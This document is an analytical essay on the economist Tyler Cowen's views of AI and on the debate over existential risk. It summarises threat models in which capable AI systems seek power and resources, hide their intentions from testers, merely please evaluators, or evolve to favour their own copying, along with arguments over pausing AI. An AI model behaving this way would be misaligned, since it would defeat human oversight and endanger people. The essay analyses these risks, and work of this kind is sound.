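# Tyler Cowen on AI: why he doubts predictions of doom and expects modest, lasting growth

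## Who Tyler Cowen is and what he thinks AI can do

Tyler Cowen (born 1962) is an American economist and one of the better-known skeptics of the view that artificial intelligence may wipe out humanity. Unlike skeptics who think AI is overrated, he is also one of its keenest users. He earned his doctorate at Harvard under Thomas Schelling, a game theorist known for his work on nuclear deterrence. According to the Athenaeum Review's contributor note, *Tyler Cowen*, he holds the Holbert L. Harris Chair of Economics at George Mason University in Virginia and is chairman and faculty director of its Mercatus Center, an institute for market-oriented policy research.

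Most of his readers know him for his work outside the university. He has written the blog Marginal Revolution with his colleague Alex Tabarrok since 2003 and hosted the interview podcast Conversations with Tyler since 2015. In 2018 he founded Emergent Ventures, a grant program for people with unproven ideas. He wrote for The New York Times for about ten years and joined Bloomberg in July 2016 (Roush, 2016, *Cowen joins Bloomberg View as columnist*). In April 2025 he left for The Free Press, a start-up run by the journalist Bari Weiss. He was still writing there in December 2026, when he posted an excerpt from *AI is about to expose you* (2026), a column on how quickly people's use of AI shows whether they are lazy or curious.

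### Three books before ChatGPT

Cowen came to AI through his work on economic growth. In *The Great Stagnation* (2011), he argued that the United States had long grown fast by picking low-hanging fruit: cheap land, great inventions, and the schooling of people who had had little education. By the 1970s, on his account, most of that fruit was gone, and median incomes grew more slowly. He thought the internet had since given people a lot of enjoyment but added much less to measurable output. He still expected the stagnation to end, and wrote in the book's subtitle that America would "(eventually)" feel better.

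In *Average Is Over* (2013), Cowen predicted how intelligent machines would affect wages. He expected people whose skills complement the machines, perhaps 10 to 15 percent of Americans, to prosper, while the pay of people who compete with the machines would stagnate or fall. His model was freestyle chess, in which a player may consult any program during the game. At the time, a person working with several engines could beat an engine playing alone, and the best partners were not always the strongest players. Cowen had himself been New Jersey's youngest state chess champion, at fifteen. The example is now dated because engines have become so strong that a human partner adds very little.

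In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), the philosophical book of the three, Cowen argues that societies should maximize the sustainable rate of economic growth, within limits set by human rights. His argument relies on compounding. An economy that grows 2 percent a year is about 7.2 times as large after a century, while one that grows 1 percent a year is only 2.7 times as large. Whether that gap matters today depends on the discount rate, which is how much less we value a benefit for each year we have to wait for it. At 5 percent a year, a benefit a hundred years away counts for less than a hundredth of the same benefit now. Cowen holds that we should discount the welfare of future people little or not at all.

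Applied to AI, this premise makes a permanent gain in growth enormously valuable. It also makes any reduction in the chance of extinction enormously valuable, because after extinction there would be no later generations. Someone who accepts the book's ethics could therefore want to speed up AI or campaign for a pause, depending on what they believe about the risk and about anyone's ability to reduce it.

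### The claim that o3 is AGI

Cowen is calm about extinction even though he thinks AI is already powerful. On April 16, 2025, OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and Cowen declared the same day that it was artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually means AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks, but it has no settled definition. In *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), a post on Marginal Revolution, he instead suggested asking the model a lot of questions and then asking yourself, "just how much smarter was I expecting AGI to be?" He dismissed benchmarks and compared AGI to pornography, which people know when they see it.

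A day later, in *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025), he gave examples. He had asked o3 why Roberto Bolaño's prose is so electrifying, why early paintings by David Burliuk sell for more than late ones, and how Donald Trump's trade policy would affect Knoxville, Tennessee. He reported that human experts had a hard time doing as well, and said he had talked with the man at the center of the Burliuk market. He admitted that o3 made mistakes and could fail on quite simple questions. He said he did not mind if others didn't call it AGI, so long as they admitted that it "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast array of topics.

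The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT), responded in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*. His main complaint was that Cowen had ignored existing definitions of AGI, including those of the people who coined the term. The classic definition is roughly a system that can do any cognitive task a human can. Marcus also objected that Cowen gave no reason why o3 qualified when earlier models had not, and that o3 plainly fell short of the classic definition. Colin Fraser, another skeptic, found that o3 got only about 87 percent of a set of simple additions right, while ordinary software gets them all right. Marcus also recalled that Cowen had once posted, and then deleted, a Francis Bacon quotation that ChatGPT had made up.

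Marcus has the stronger argument about the definition. A test that depends on what the user expected gives different results for different users, and it is easier to pass for anyone who expected little. Cowen's evidence was also limited to essay questions that he judged himself, knowing which answers came from the machine. That leaves Cowen's claim about the breadth of the model's abilities, and a less partisan observer came close to agreeing with it. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor quoted in Willison (2025), called o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 a "jagged AGI", superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that it often takes a human expert to know which areas those are.

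Cowen has not used the term AGI quite consistently. In *The Marginal Revolution* (2026), a short book that shares its name with the blog, he gives two of the usual definitions: a machine that surpasses humans at most intellectual and reasoning tasks, or a program that can do most non-physical jobs. He then remarks that "non-crazy people" expect AGI within a year or two, as if it had not arrived. The line may be left over from an early draft, since a nearby footnote records a prompt he typed in March 2024. His three questions to o3 are relevant to the first definition but hardly to the second, because writing a good paragraph about Knoxville is little evidence that a program can do most non-physical jobs.

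Cowen also wrote in the April 2025 post that AGI, "however you define it, is not much of a social event per se," a claim that matters more to his wider position than the label does. He thought people would take a long time to learn to use it properly, and he did not expect the prices of securities to move much. Because he separates what AI can do from its effect on society, he can rate the models highly and still expect AI to add only about half a percentage point a year to growth. His 2023 essay against slowing AI does not depend on the models being weak either. He has remained enthusiastic since o3. The Free Press' list of his columns includes one from February 2026 that hails AI systems building their own code as a breakthrough for the history books.

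### Writing with AI, and for it

He has arranged his own work around these beliefs. In 2023 he published *GOAT*, a book on who was the greatest economist of all time, as a "generative book" with an AI that readers could question about it. According to the Niskanen Center's short biography, *Tyler Cowen*, readers were invited to use an AI assistant to enhance their reading of the book or replace it entirely.

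He also writes for AI readers and tells others to do the same. In a Bloomberg column of January 2025, *If You Are Reading This, AI, Please Be Kind*, reprinted as *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*, he gave several reasons. Anyone who thinks the models lack information or are wrong about something can improve them by putting better material online, preferably free to read. Doing so also brings influence, because more and more people will ask models their questions (Cowen said he already used LLMs at least ten times as much as Google). He conjectured that models may be more likely to pass on the ideas of writers who treat them as important, since they have learned human norms of reciprocity. Finally, writing for AI offers a kind of immortality, because a model that has learned from a person's writings could tell his great-grandchildren what he thought.

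*Joshua Rothman on the future of reading* (2025), a Marginal Revolution post, quotes a New Yorker account of how Cowen began blogging about unremarkable parts of his childhood, such as ages four to seven, so that future AIs could write a good biography of him. In *Writing For The AIs*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander agreed that writing for AIs might in theory be among the most influential things a writer can do, but said that in practice it left him "mostly muddled and occasionally creeped out."

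When Cowen explained his change of employer in *The Free Press* (2025), he predicted that good AI programs would "pretty soon" write better columns than most of those top outlets accept. He expected that AI would displace impersonal writing based on public information, while writers with a known personality would keep their readers. He moved to a personality-driven start-up partly because of that forecast.

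### AI and the decline of economic intuition

In his 2026 book, Cowen extends the forecast to his own profession. The book is about marginalism, the idea that the value of a thing depends on how much of it one already has. Water is cheaper than diamonds because most people have plenty of water, so one more glass is worth little to them. William Stanley Jevons, Léon Walras and Carl Menger each worked this out in the early 1870s. Economists have used the idea ever since, looking for the incentive at the margin and explaining behavior in terms an educated outsider could follow. Cowen can easily imagine marginalism being a "historical curiosity" in less than twenty years.

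His main exhibit is finance, where the data are best and mistakes cost the most. In the 1960s economists derived the Capital Asset Pricing Model from the premise that an extra dollar means less to a person the more dollars he has, so that investors dislike risk and want payment for bearing it. In the usual notation,

E(Rᵢ) = R_f + βᵢ [E(R_m) − R_f], with βᵢ = Cov(Rᵢ, R_m) / Var(R_m).

In the capital asset pricing model, an asset's expected return equals the risk-free rate plus a premium that depends on beta, a measure of how closely the asset moves with the whole market. The reasoning is easy to grasp, but, as Cowen recounts, Eugene Fama and Kenneth French showed in 1992 that beta explained nothing about expected returns. Economists then looked for other factors and settled on five or six. A recent machine-learning model by Antoine Didisheim and colleagues uses 360,000 factors, too many for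 anyone to grasp intuitively, and its pricing errors are 54.8 percent smaller than those of a standard six-factor model.

Cowen expects the same thing to happen elsewhere. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan trained an algorithm on 51,751 observations of defendants and judges' decisions about them. The pixels of the mug shot alone accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in those decisions, and the algorithm led the researchers to a hypothesis that experts had missed, that a heavy-set face affects what the judge decides. Cowen ends by suggesting that perhaps economists' intuitions were never much good and the profession prized them as a "security blanket."

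Much of the shift away from theory in economics happened before modern AI. By one measure that Cowen cites, the share of theoretical papers in three top journals fell by 31.6 percentage points between 1963 and 2011. The damaging evidence against beta, a measure of a stock's market risk, came thirty years before ChatGPT. AI is the latest contributor to this long shift, so the evidence that the shift has occurred is stronger than the evidence that AI will complete it.

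There is a sharper objection in New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026): Cowen treats performance as if it were understanding. An LLM produces excellent language, but since nobody understands how it does so, it hardly counts as a new way of understanding language. The blogger put this to the chatbot that comes with the book, and the chatbot largely agreed, likening LLMs to a telescope more than to Newton's mechanics. (Chatbots agree easily, so one should not make too much of the concession.)

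The objection matters little to a trader, who needs only the prediction. It matters more to a government that wants to know what an untried tax will do, because it has no past data on the tax and has usually relied on an economist's understanding of why people act as they do. Cowen points to one possible substitute, a method by Benjamin Manning, Kehang Zhu and John Horton in which LLMs act as the buyers and sellers and the researcher changes the rules to see what happens, though he says its usefulness "remains to be seen."

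### How good AI-written economics is

In November 2026 Cowen posted *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (2026), an excerpt from The Economist that compares errors in the two groups' work. David Yanagizawa-Drott and Olaf Willner had run an AI verifier over 1,000 papers from APE, a project in which AI agents write economics papers. It found errors in all of them and at least one severe error in 842, in some cases enough to invalidate the headline result. The verification firm Refine used several leading AI models and a human reviewer to check 100 papers, drawn at random from those that the top five journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026. They found 4,158 issues, most of them minor, and about one paper in ten had a grave error.

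The Economist warned that the two figures, 84 percent and roughly 10 percent, are not directly comparable. Different checkers produced them, and "severe" in one exercise may not mean the same as "grave" in the other. The human papers had also passed review by the most demanding referees in the field. It would be fairer to compare raw AI output with the drafts that economists send to journals, or the ones they abandon.

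The checkers are a weak point too. In *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), a post from June, Cowen had quoted an experiment by Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University, who gave several models four published theory papers that he knew contained mistakes. None of the models found a true error without substantial human guidance. Four papers is a small sample, and theory is a special case, but the result is a reason not to rely heavily on any AI's count of errors.

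AI has done better in other tests. *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026), which Cowen posted in April, describes a tournament by Serafin Grundl in which three AI systems and human researchers submitted code and write-ups. The humans finished last whichever model reviewed the work. All the reviewers were AI models, so a preference for AI-written work could explain some of the result. In *AI economic research is getting really good*, Irwin (2026) called the tools "shockingly good" at much of the work economists do. He was prompted by a website of economic analysis that the Harvard economist Jason Furman had built with AI.

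People still seem to be ahead of AI in ideas. One study in The Economist's article compared APE papers with published ones and found that they differed mostly in their ideas and less in execution. This only partly fits Cowen's forecast, because choosing a good question is one of the main uses of an economist's intuition.

AI is already useful for checking and repeating old research, and it often finds problems in the original work. Matthew Schwartz, Isaiah Andrews and Jesse Shapiro, whose abstract Cowen quoted in *Merging LLMs and economics research* (2026), had an LLM rerun the calculations behind 4,452 published articles using the original data and code. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices, and in 923 cases it developed an extension of the original work. Benjamin Kohler of ETH Zürich and colleagues gave AI the harder task of reproducing 48 social-science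 papers from only the raw data and a description of the method. When the results disagreed, the AI and the original researchers were at fault about equally often, and the better the model, the more often the researchers were at fault.

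## Radical uncertainty and the case against slowing AI

Cowen's calm about extinction rests on a view about prediction, not on a low opinion of the models, which he rates highly. Cowen (2023) set out this view in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, an essay he posted on Marginal Revolution on March 27, 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

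Cowen says most Americans have always taken for granted their country's global dominance, which has kept them physically safe, and the absence of radical technological change. He thinks AI will end the technological calm, and that events in Ukraine and Taiwan may end the dominance. He argues that nobody can predict where this will lead, just as no one at the start of printing or the fossil-fuel era had much idea of what would follow. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", because the calm is ending whatever anyone does and waiting would help China. He also thinks people should keep working on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend.

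Bloggers were arguing about the essay within days. According to the blog roundup *AI risks* (2023), the economics writer Noah Smith broadly agreed with Cowen, while Scott Alexander disagreed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on AI news, answered the essay almost line by line.

### What people can foresee

Cowen's evidence is historical. The printing press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. No one in Gutenberg's day foresaw these effects. Cowen thinks that anyone redoing history would still choose the press "in a heartbeat". He thinks the same of fire, although a cautious person could have objected that it would burn everything.

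Mowshowitz agrees that no one could have predicted the details, but he questions what counts as a prediction. Someone who watched early humans master fire might have guessed that they would multiply, harness more of nature and crowd out other animals. Early in the Industrial Revolution, someone might have guessed that industrial countries would dominate the rest. Both guesses are vague, but they would have been right. A forecast of extinction is vague in the same way, since it need not name a date or a mechanism. A reader of Mowshowitz's reply gave the example of engineers, who don't need to know how nuclear power will change society to tell in advance that a particular reactor design might melt down.

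The historical record is also biased, because no one would be left to look back on a technology that killed everyone. The technologies on Cowen's list extended what people could do, whereas Mowshowitz expects AI to become more intelligent than people, work faster and pursue goals without them. If he is right, fire and printing are poor guides to the effects of AI.

Cowen has a stronger case if he means forecasts of AI itself. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander notes that AI has moved faster since 2017 than most people expected. That shows how bad the forecasts were, but the error is not reassuring, because it left people less time to prepare than they thought they had.

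### One scenario or many

Cowen calls existential risk from AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future you might be trying to imagine." This treats extinction as a single scenario. Suppose instead that the future divides into 1,000 scenarios, each with a probability of 0.1 percent. The probability of extinction is then a sum:

P(extinction) = Σ pᵢ, taken over every scenario i in which humanity dies out.

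With 1,000 equally likely scenarios, each has only a 0.1 percent chance of happening, but the total risk is 60 percent if 600 of them end badly. Cowen's argument therefore needs a premise about how many scenarios end badly, and he does not supply one.

Mowshowitz thinks most do. People are already trying to turn language models into agents, so someone will give a very capable system an ambitious goal. Control over resources, and over anyone who might interfere, is useful for almost any such goal. A system that is smarter and faster than people and can copy itself will be able to take that control. Most goals it might then pursue leave little room for human beings. He sees doom as the default, though he does not put the chance at 99 percent, and he thinks the exact route hardly matters.

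This is a proper answer to Cowen, but each step is open to doubt, especially the last. Mowshowitz supports that step partly by noting that most possible minds, and most possible arrangements of matter, contain nothing that people value. But companies train their models on human writing and keep the ones people find useful, rather than picking at random from all possible minds. Nobody knows how much safer this makes the models, and we can't find out by counting possible minds.

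Alexander makes a simpler objection, accusing Cowen of the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy," the argument that because we have no idea what will happen, "it'll be fine." That is a little unfair, because Cowen expects a great deal of disruption and gives other reasons for going ahead. But he also predicts in the essay that the good will "considerably outweigh the bad," and he can't justify that forecast either if nobody can foresee even the medium-term effects of a radical technology.

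Cowen has a psychological explanation for the pessimists. Destroying is easier than creating, and destruction is easier to describe than how a complicated order holds together, so someone who reasons about the future from a blank slate will grow gloomier the longer he continues. Cowen is especially wary of long arguments built on concepts from LessWrong, a forum with a long history of discussing AI risk. This is a fair warning about armchair reasoning, but it doesn't show that the pessimists' conclusion is false. Mowshowitz says he almost never hears anyone argue that way. In his view, order has held up so far because human intelligence worked to maintain it and no rival intelligence was working toward other ends.

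The worry has also spread far beyond one forum. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Cowen can reply that researchers are no better than anyone else at predicting the long run. He has since asked those who are worried for formal models and market bets.

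### Alignment as an institutional problem

Cowen supports work on alignment and has funded some of it through Emergent Ventures. He thinks the problem resembles that of keeping institutions working for the people they are supposed to serve. Companies, armies and government departments all drift from those people's aims. No society has solved this permanently, and most rely on audits, courts, elections and competition to manage it. By that standard, people don't need proof that an AI is safe before they use it, any more than they need it for a bank.

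The comparison works best while the AIs are no more capable than whoever is checking them. Institutions have also so far consisted of people, who go home at night, fear prison and sometimes talk to reporters. A company that set out to harm everyone would have trouble with its own staff, but might not if the staff were AIs.

Cowen also holds that many competing AIs would limit a catastrophe, since the others could restrain one that went wrong. That depends on whether the AIs fail independently and how many it would take to cause a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five AIs has a 10 percent chance of turning against people. If it takes all five to overpower humanity and they fail independently, the danger is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If they share a training method and a hidden flaw, they may all fail together, and the danger is close to 10 percent, about the same as with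 one AI. If a single rogue AI is enough, because attack is easier than defense, adding AIs increases the danger. The chance that at least one of five independent AIs turns is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Competition could also reward the AIs most willing to cheat.

### How much a small risk matters

Mowshowitz reads the essay as applying *Stubborn Attachments* to AI, arguing that we should pursue growth because the long run is unpredictable. But with the low discount rate that Cowen defends in that book, even a small chance of extinction is a serious matter.

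A rough calculation gives an idea of how small. Take Cowen's estimate that AI will add half a percentage point a year to growth, and suppose that a pause delays this by one year. Output in every later year is then about 0.5 percent lower than it would have been, while extinction would cost all of it. Let V be the value of the whole future, and assume that it is proportional to output. If the pause reduces the probability of extinction by Δp, it is worth having when

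Δp × V > 0.005 × V, that is, when Δp > 0.005.

So a one-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in 200, and a six-month pause if it lowers the risk by more than one in 400. V cancels out, so the result does not depend on there being enormous numbers of future people. Someone who discounted the future at 5 percent a year would require a larger reduction in risk, because the lost growth starts immediately and extinction may be decades away.

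Cowen can reply that a pause might not reduce the risk, and could even increase it by giving the lead to less careful developers or by delaying the help AI could offer against other existential risks. That is possible, but it is also a forecast. A radical agnostic has no basis for saying that a pause would reduce the risk by less than one in 200, so Cowen's case against pausing must rest on something other than agnosticism.

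### The end of the calm period

Cowen anticipates the objection that you wouldn't board a plane if you were radically uncertain whether it could land. He answers that we can't stay on the ground, because American dominance and slow technological change are ending anyway. In his view, people will face radical uncertainty with or without AI, and the question is whether they "at least get something" in return.

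Mowshowitz doubts that things were ever so calm. In his lifetime people went from rotary telephones to spending most of the day online, and in March 2020 ordinary life changed within weeks. He accepts that AI will keep advancing, and he saw no hope of preventing GPT-5. But he wants to work on making AI safe beforehand, just as he would work on airplane safety before takeoff if everyone had to fly.

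I think he has the better argument here, since the end of stasis doesn't determine how fast AI should advance. Many rates of progress lie between a permanent ban and full speed, and some leave more time for alignment work than others. Trouble over Taiwan is a reason to add a second upheaval only if AI would help with the first. Cowen believes it would, by prolonging American dominance, so this part of his case depends on his argument about China.

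### The pause letter and regulation

Two days after the essay, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause. The letter, reproduced in *FLI open letter* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari signed it. Meyer (2023) reported in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* that much of the early commentary was critical. Mowshowitz remarked in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that Cowen was "very opposed to a pause" and quickly passed on the other opponents' views.

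On April 3, Cowen (2023) argued in *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* that a slowdown would politicize AI, damage national security and perhaps drive talent out of some of America's most innovative companies, all for very little benefit. He expected even a voluntary pause to attract regulators and Congress. He also asked what proof would allow work to resume, and feared that politicians would extend the delay indefinitely.

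The question about proof is Cowen's best point. Nobody has a method for proving that a new model is safe, and part of the worry is that a model might hide its intentions from its testers. A pause that required such proof before it ended could therefore continue by default. That is a reason to give any pause an end date or a definite test. It is a reason to reject pauses altogether only if politicians would ignore those terms. AI also became politicized without a pause. By March 2026, Anthropic and the Department of Defense were in open conflict over the use of Claude in government work.

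Cowen's later statements also show his distrust of the state. The description of his May 2023 EconTalk episode, quoted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), summed up his complaint that the worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. In March 2026 he published *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* in The Free Press, with a summary that called government brakes on AI tempting and added, "Unfortunately, our enemies won't." According to a summary in TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), he argued against nationalizing AI because private companies built the strongest models and governments have a poor record with advanced software. He makes an exception for measures aimed at China. In April 2025, TBPN Digest (2025) reported, he considered export controls worth trying, though he was unsure they would work.

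### China and the calls for a slowdown

In the 2023 essay, Cowen asked why America should wait and get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He saw no prospect of international cooperation, because governments could not revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine.

Mowshowitz replied that we can't infer how dangerous the race is from an argument for racing, even a sound one. In his made-up example, humanity has a 50 percent chance of dying if America builds AGI quickly and a 75 percent chance if China builds it. He said America should then go first, but regretfully and without pretending that the 50 percent is close to zero. He also doubted that China could make real progress without imitating American work.

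Cowen's later remarks partly support that doubt. On The Long Game's *AI With a Western Soul (with Tyler Cowen)* (2026), a foreign-policy podcast, he called the Western outlook of the smartest AIs arguably "the biggest soft power win in all of human history." In 2025, TBPN Digest reported, he said that the Chinese systems DeepSeek and Manus were built on American foundations and would be much dumber without the Western reasoning. If he is right, a Chinese lead would be less alien than he feared in 2023, and an American slowdown might slow China as well. He can still answer that the Chinese government would control the systems, whatever their outlook.

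By the summer of 2026, pressure to slow down was coming from inside the industry. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They wanted Washington to back an international effort to build the tools for pacing development, but did not ask any company to slow down right away, Fortune (2026) noted. In the prisoner's dilemma Axios refers to, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. That supports Cowen's case against slowing down alone, but it also makes an enforceable agreement valuable.

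A few days later, in an August column for The Free Press, Cowen recalled a friend asking what could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI. His answer was "Not much." He granted that a major AI company might go bankrupt, and mentioned a hedge fund, Situational Awareness, that had lost $35 billion in two weeks in July. But Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash, and he expected AI's foundation to survive a crash too. He wrote that economic and political circumstances would affect the exact speed, but the logic of the technology would matter most.

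This is hard to reconcile with his 2023 warning that a pause could last indefinitely. The two claims are consistent if he means that American politicians could hold back American companies while AI advanced elsewhere, but then his argument again depends on the premise about China.

In September the heads of the laboratories joined the calls for a slowdown. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped for voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established", in a passage quoted by Sloan (2026) in *Pacing consensus*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, called the exponential growth of AI a "warning sign that we need to slow down" in an interview reported in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). In December, Axios' *AI leaders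 beg* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed Amodei's call.

A slowdown is now harder to describe as something that outsiders would impose on America's leading companies. Some enthusiasts for fast progress also favor pacing. Rao (2026) uses the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*. Yet the companies have not slowed. In November a group found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). So far, this is what one would expect from Cowen's "Not much," and also from companies caught in a prisoner's dilemma.

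The prospects for an agreement with China looked poor for most of the year. In June, Ferguson saw little sign of an arms control agreement (*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, 2026). In September, Parekh compared warnings published by American laboratory leaders and found that China was not producing similar essays (*AI*, 2026). Noah Smith, who had broadly sided with Cowen in 2023, now wanted both the skeptics and China to be "properly scared" (*Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, 2026).

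After a summit in September, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control." Cowen was therefore too sweeping in 2023 when he said that no cooperation was on the table. But a slowdown would need limits on both countries that each could verify, and neither government has announced any.

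## The demand for formal models and market bets

Cowen asks people who think AI will probably kill everyone to publish a formal model that shows how it would happen, and to hold investments that pay off if they are right.

Cowen made the first request, for a formal model, in April 2023, within weeks of his essay on radical agnosticism. In the Marginal Revolution post *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (2023), he asked GPT-4 for the leading refereed paper with a formal model or calibration showing that the risk from AGI is fairly high. The answer listed a report on malicious uses of AI and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but included the caveats that the report had no calibration and the book was not refereed. Cowen took this to mean that there was no such paper. He argued that if the chance of catastrophe is 99 percent, or even 30 percent, someone should be able to model "the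 basic mechanics and interlocking pieces." He granted that the lack of such a paper did not prove the worriers wrong.

He was blunter in May on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast. In twenty years of serious discussion, he said, "there isn't a single model done. Period. Flat out." The forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes the exchange. Cowen compared AI with Covid and climate change, where anyone can examine a model, object to its assumptions and check it against data.

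A climate model starts from emissions, applies equations for how the air and oceans respond, and produces temperatures that scientists can check against the record. A comparable model for AI would start from companies, their customers, governments and the AIs, with assumptions about each one's goals and what it can observe of the others. Extinction would have to follow from how they respond to one another.

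Cowen raised two ideas that belong in a formal model when he answered Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who put the chance of doom above 80 percent. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), he wrote that people will keep and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days, so AIs will evolve to please. He also wrote that people can give AIs contracts that reward good work. In the standard theory, an employer can get the best possible result from a worker who doesn't mind risk by letting him bear the full gain or loss from his effort. But neither idea guarantees a good outcome. An AI that has merely learned what its testers like will also please them, and a contract works only while the employer can enforce it.

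Richard Ngo, then on OpenAI's governance team, replied in a comment that Marginal Revolution (2023) reprinted. He agreed that alignment researchers had done too little to set out their arguments in formal papers, and knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case. But he doubted that a formal model would help much, because anyone who finds the danger credible should want to investigate it, whether they put its probability at 10 percent or 90 percent. That is a good enough reason to fund research but a weaker reason for a pause, because the value of a pause depends on how likely the danger is.

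### Carlsmith, Jones and a model Cowen accepted

Cowen had already looked at the best-known structured argument and said it was "not close to counting." Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, and estimates the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AIs that plan, act as agents and understand their strategic position: 65 percent.
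- People have strong incentives to build them: 80 percent.
- Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will: 40 percent.
- Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause great damage: 65 percent.
- They go on to disempower humanity permanently: 40 percent.
- That amounts to an existential catastrophe: 95 percent.

The product is about 5 percent. Using lower and higher inputs, Carlsmith got results from about 1 percent to 40 percent. He later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

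Cowen is right that this is not the kind of model he wants. Carlsmith estimates each probability by judgment and then multiplies them. Still, the list makes disagreement more precise. A skeptic who accepts the other figures but cuts one 40 percent step to 4 percent gets a total of 0.5 percent, and can then explain why that step is so unlikely. Evidence can also support or undercut each step separately. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the steps as separate claims, including that some AIs will be aware of whether they are in training or in use.

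Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, comes closer to the form Cowen asked for. Charles Jones is a growth economist at Stanford, and a refereed journal, American Economic Review: Insights, published the paper as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simple model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a rate g and carries a probability δ of ending the world. Society should keep going as long as

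δ × v < g,

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For the United States today he takes $250,000 and $40,000, which makes v about 6. As people get richer, v rises, and at some point the extra consumption is no longer worth the danger.

With g at 10 percent and δ at 1 percent, the answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. If it loses value slowly (logarithmic utility), society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it loses value faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), society should stop after four and a half years, having become 57 percent richer and taken a 4 percent risk of extinction. If δ is 2 percent, it should not start at all, because 2 × 6 is more than 10. AI that also lengthens lives is an important exception, because longer lives directly offset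 the risk of death and can justify taking much larger risks.

Jones calls his two values of δ "completely made up." The danger is an input to the model, so the model can't show that the danger is high. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also weighs the risk against growth, and its results are again extremely sensitive to risk aversion. Jones does offer a way to test Cowen's combination of views. If AI adds only half a percentage point a year to growth, as Cowen expects, then under the rule society should go ahead only if the yearly risk of extinction is below 0.5/6, or about 0.08 percent. This limit of one in 1,200 is stricter than the one in 200 we get by counting only lost output.

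One economic model does derive a catastrophe. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024), firms use machines whose software determines how to divide output between making new machines and making goods for people. New machines inherit the software, with occasional small errors, some of which make a machine devote slightly more output to copying itself. If buyers can read the software perfectly, these machines fetch a low price, firms stop using them and they die out. But if buyers see only noisy signs of performance, small deviations go undetected and persist.

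For a small deviation ε, the copying advantage is proportional to ε, while the penalty from market prices shrinks much faster as ε falls. For example, if the advantage is ε and the penalty is 100ε², a 5 percent deviation loses more than it gains (0.25 against 0.05), but any deviation below 1 percent spreads. Repeated small steps lead to the only stable outcome, in which machines make only machines and human consumption is zero.

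"We finally have a model of some of these claims," Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), five months after EconTalk. He could no longer say that nobody had tried to build one, but he suggested giving the machines rising costs, which would slow their copying, allowing richer contracts between people and machines, and letting mutant machines prey on other machines instead of on people. These criticisms are fair. The model also leaves out any government that might switch the machines off if it saw people going hungry, and it gives no probability that the real economy will behave as the model does.

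### Can an agnostic ask for a model?

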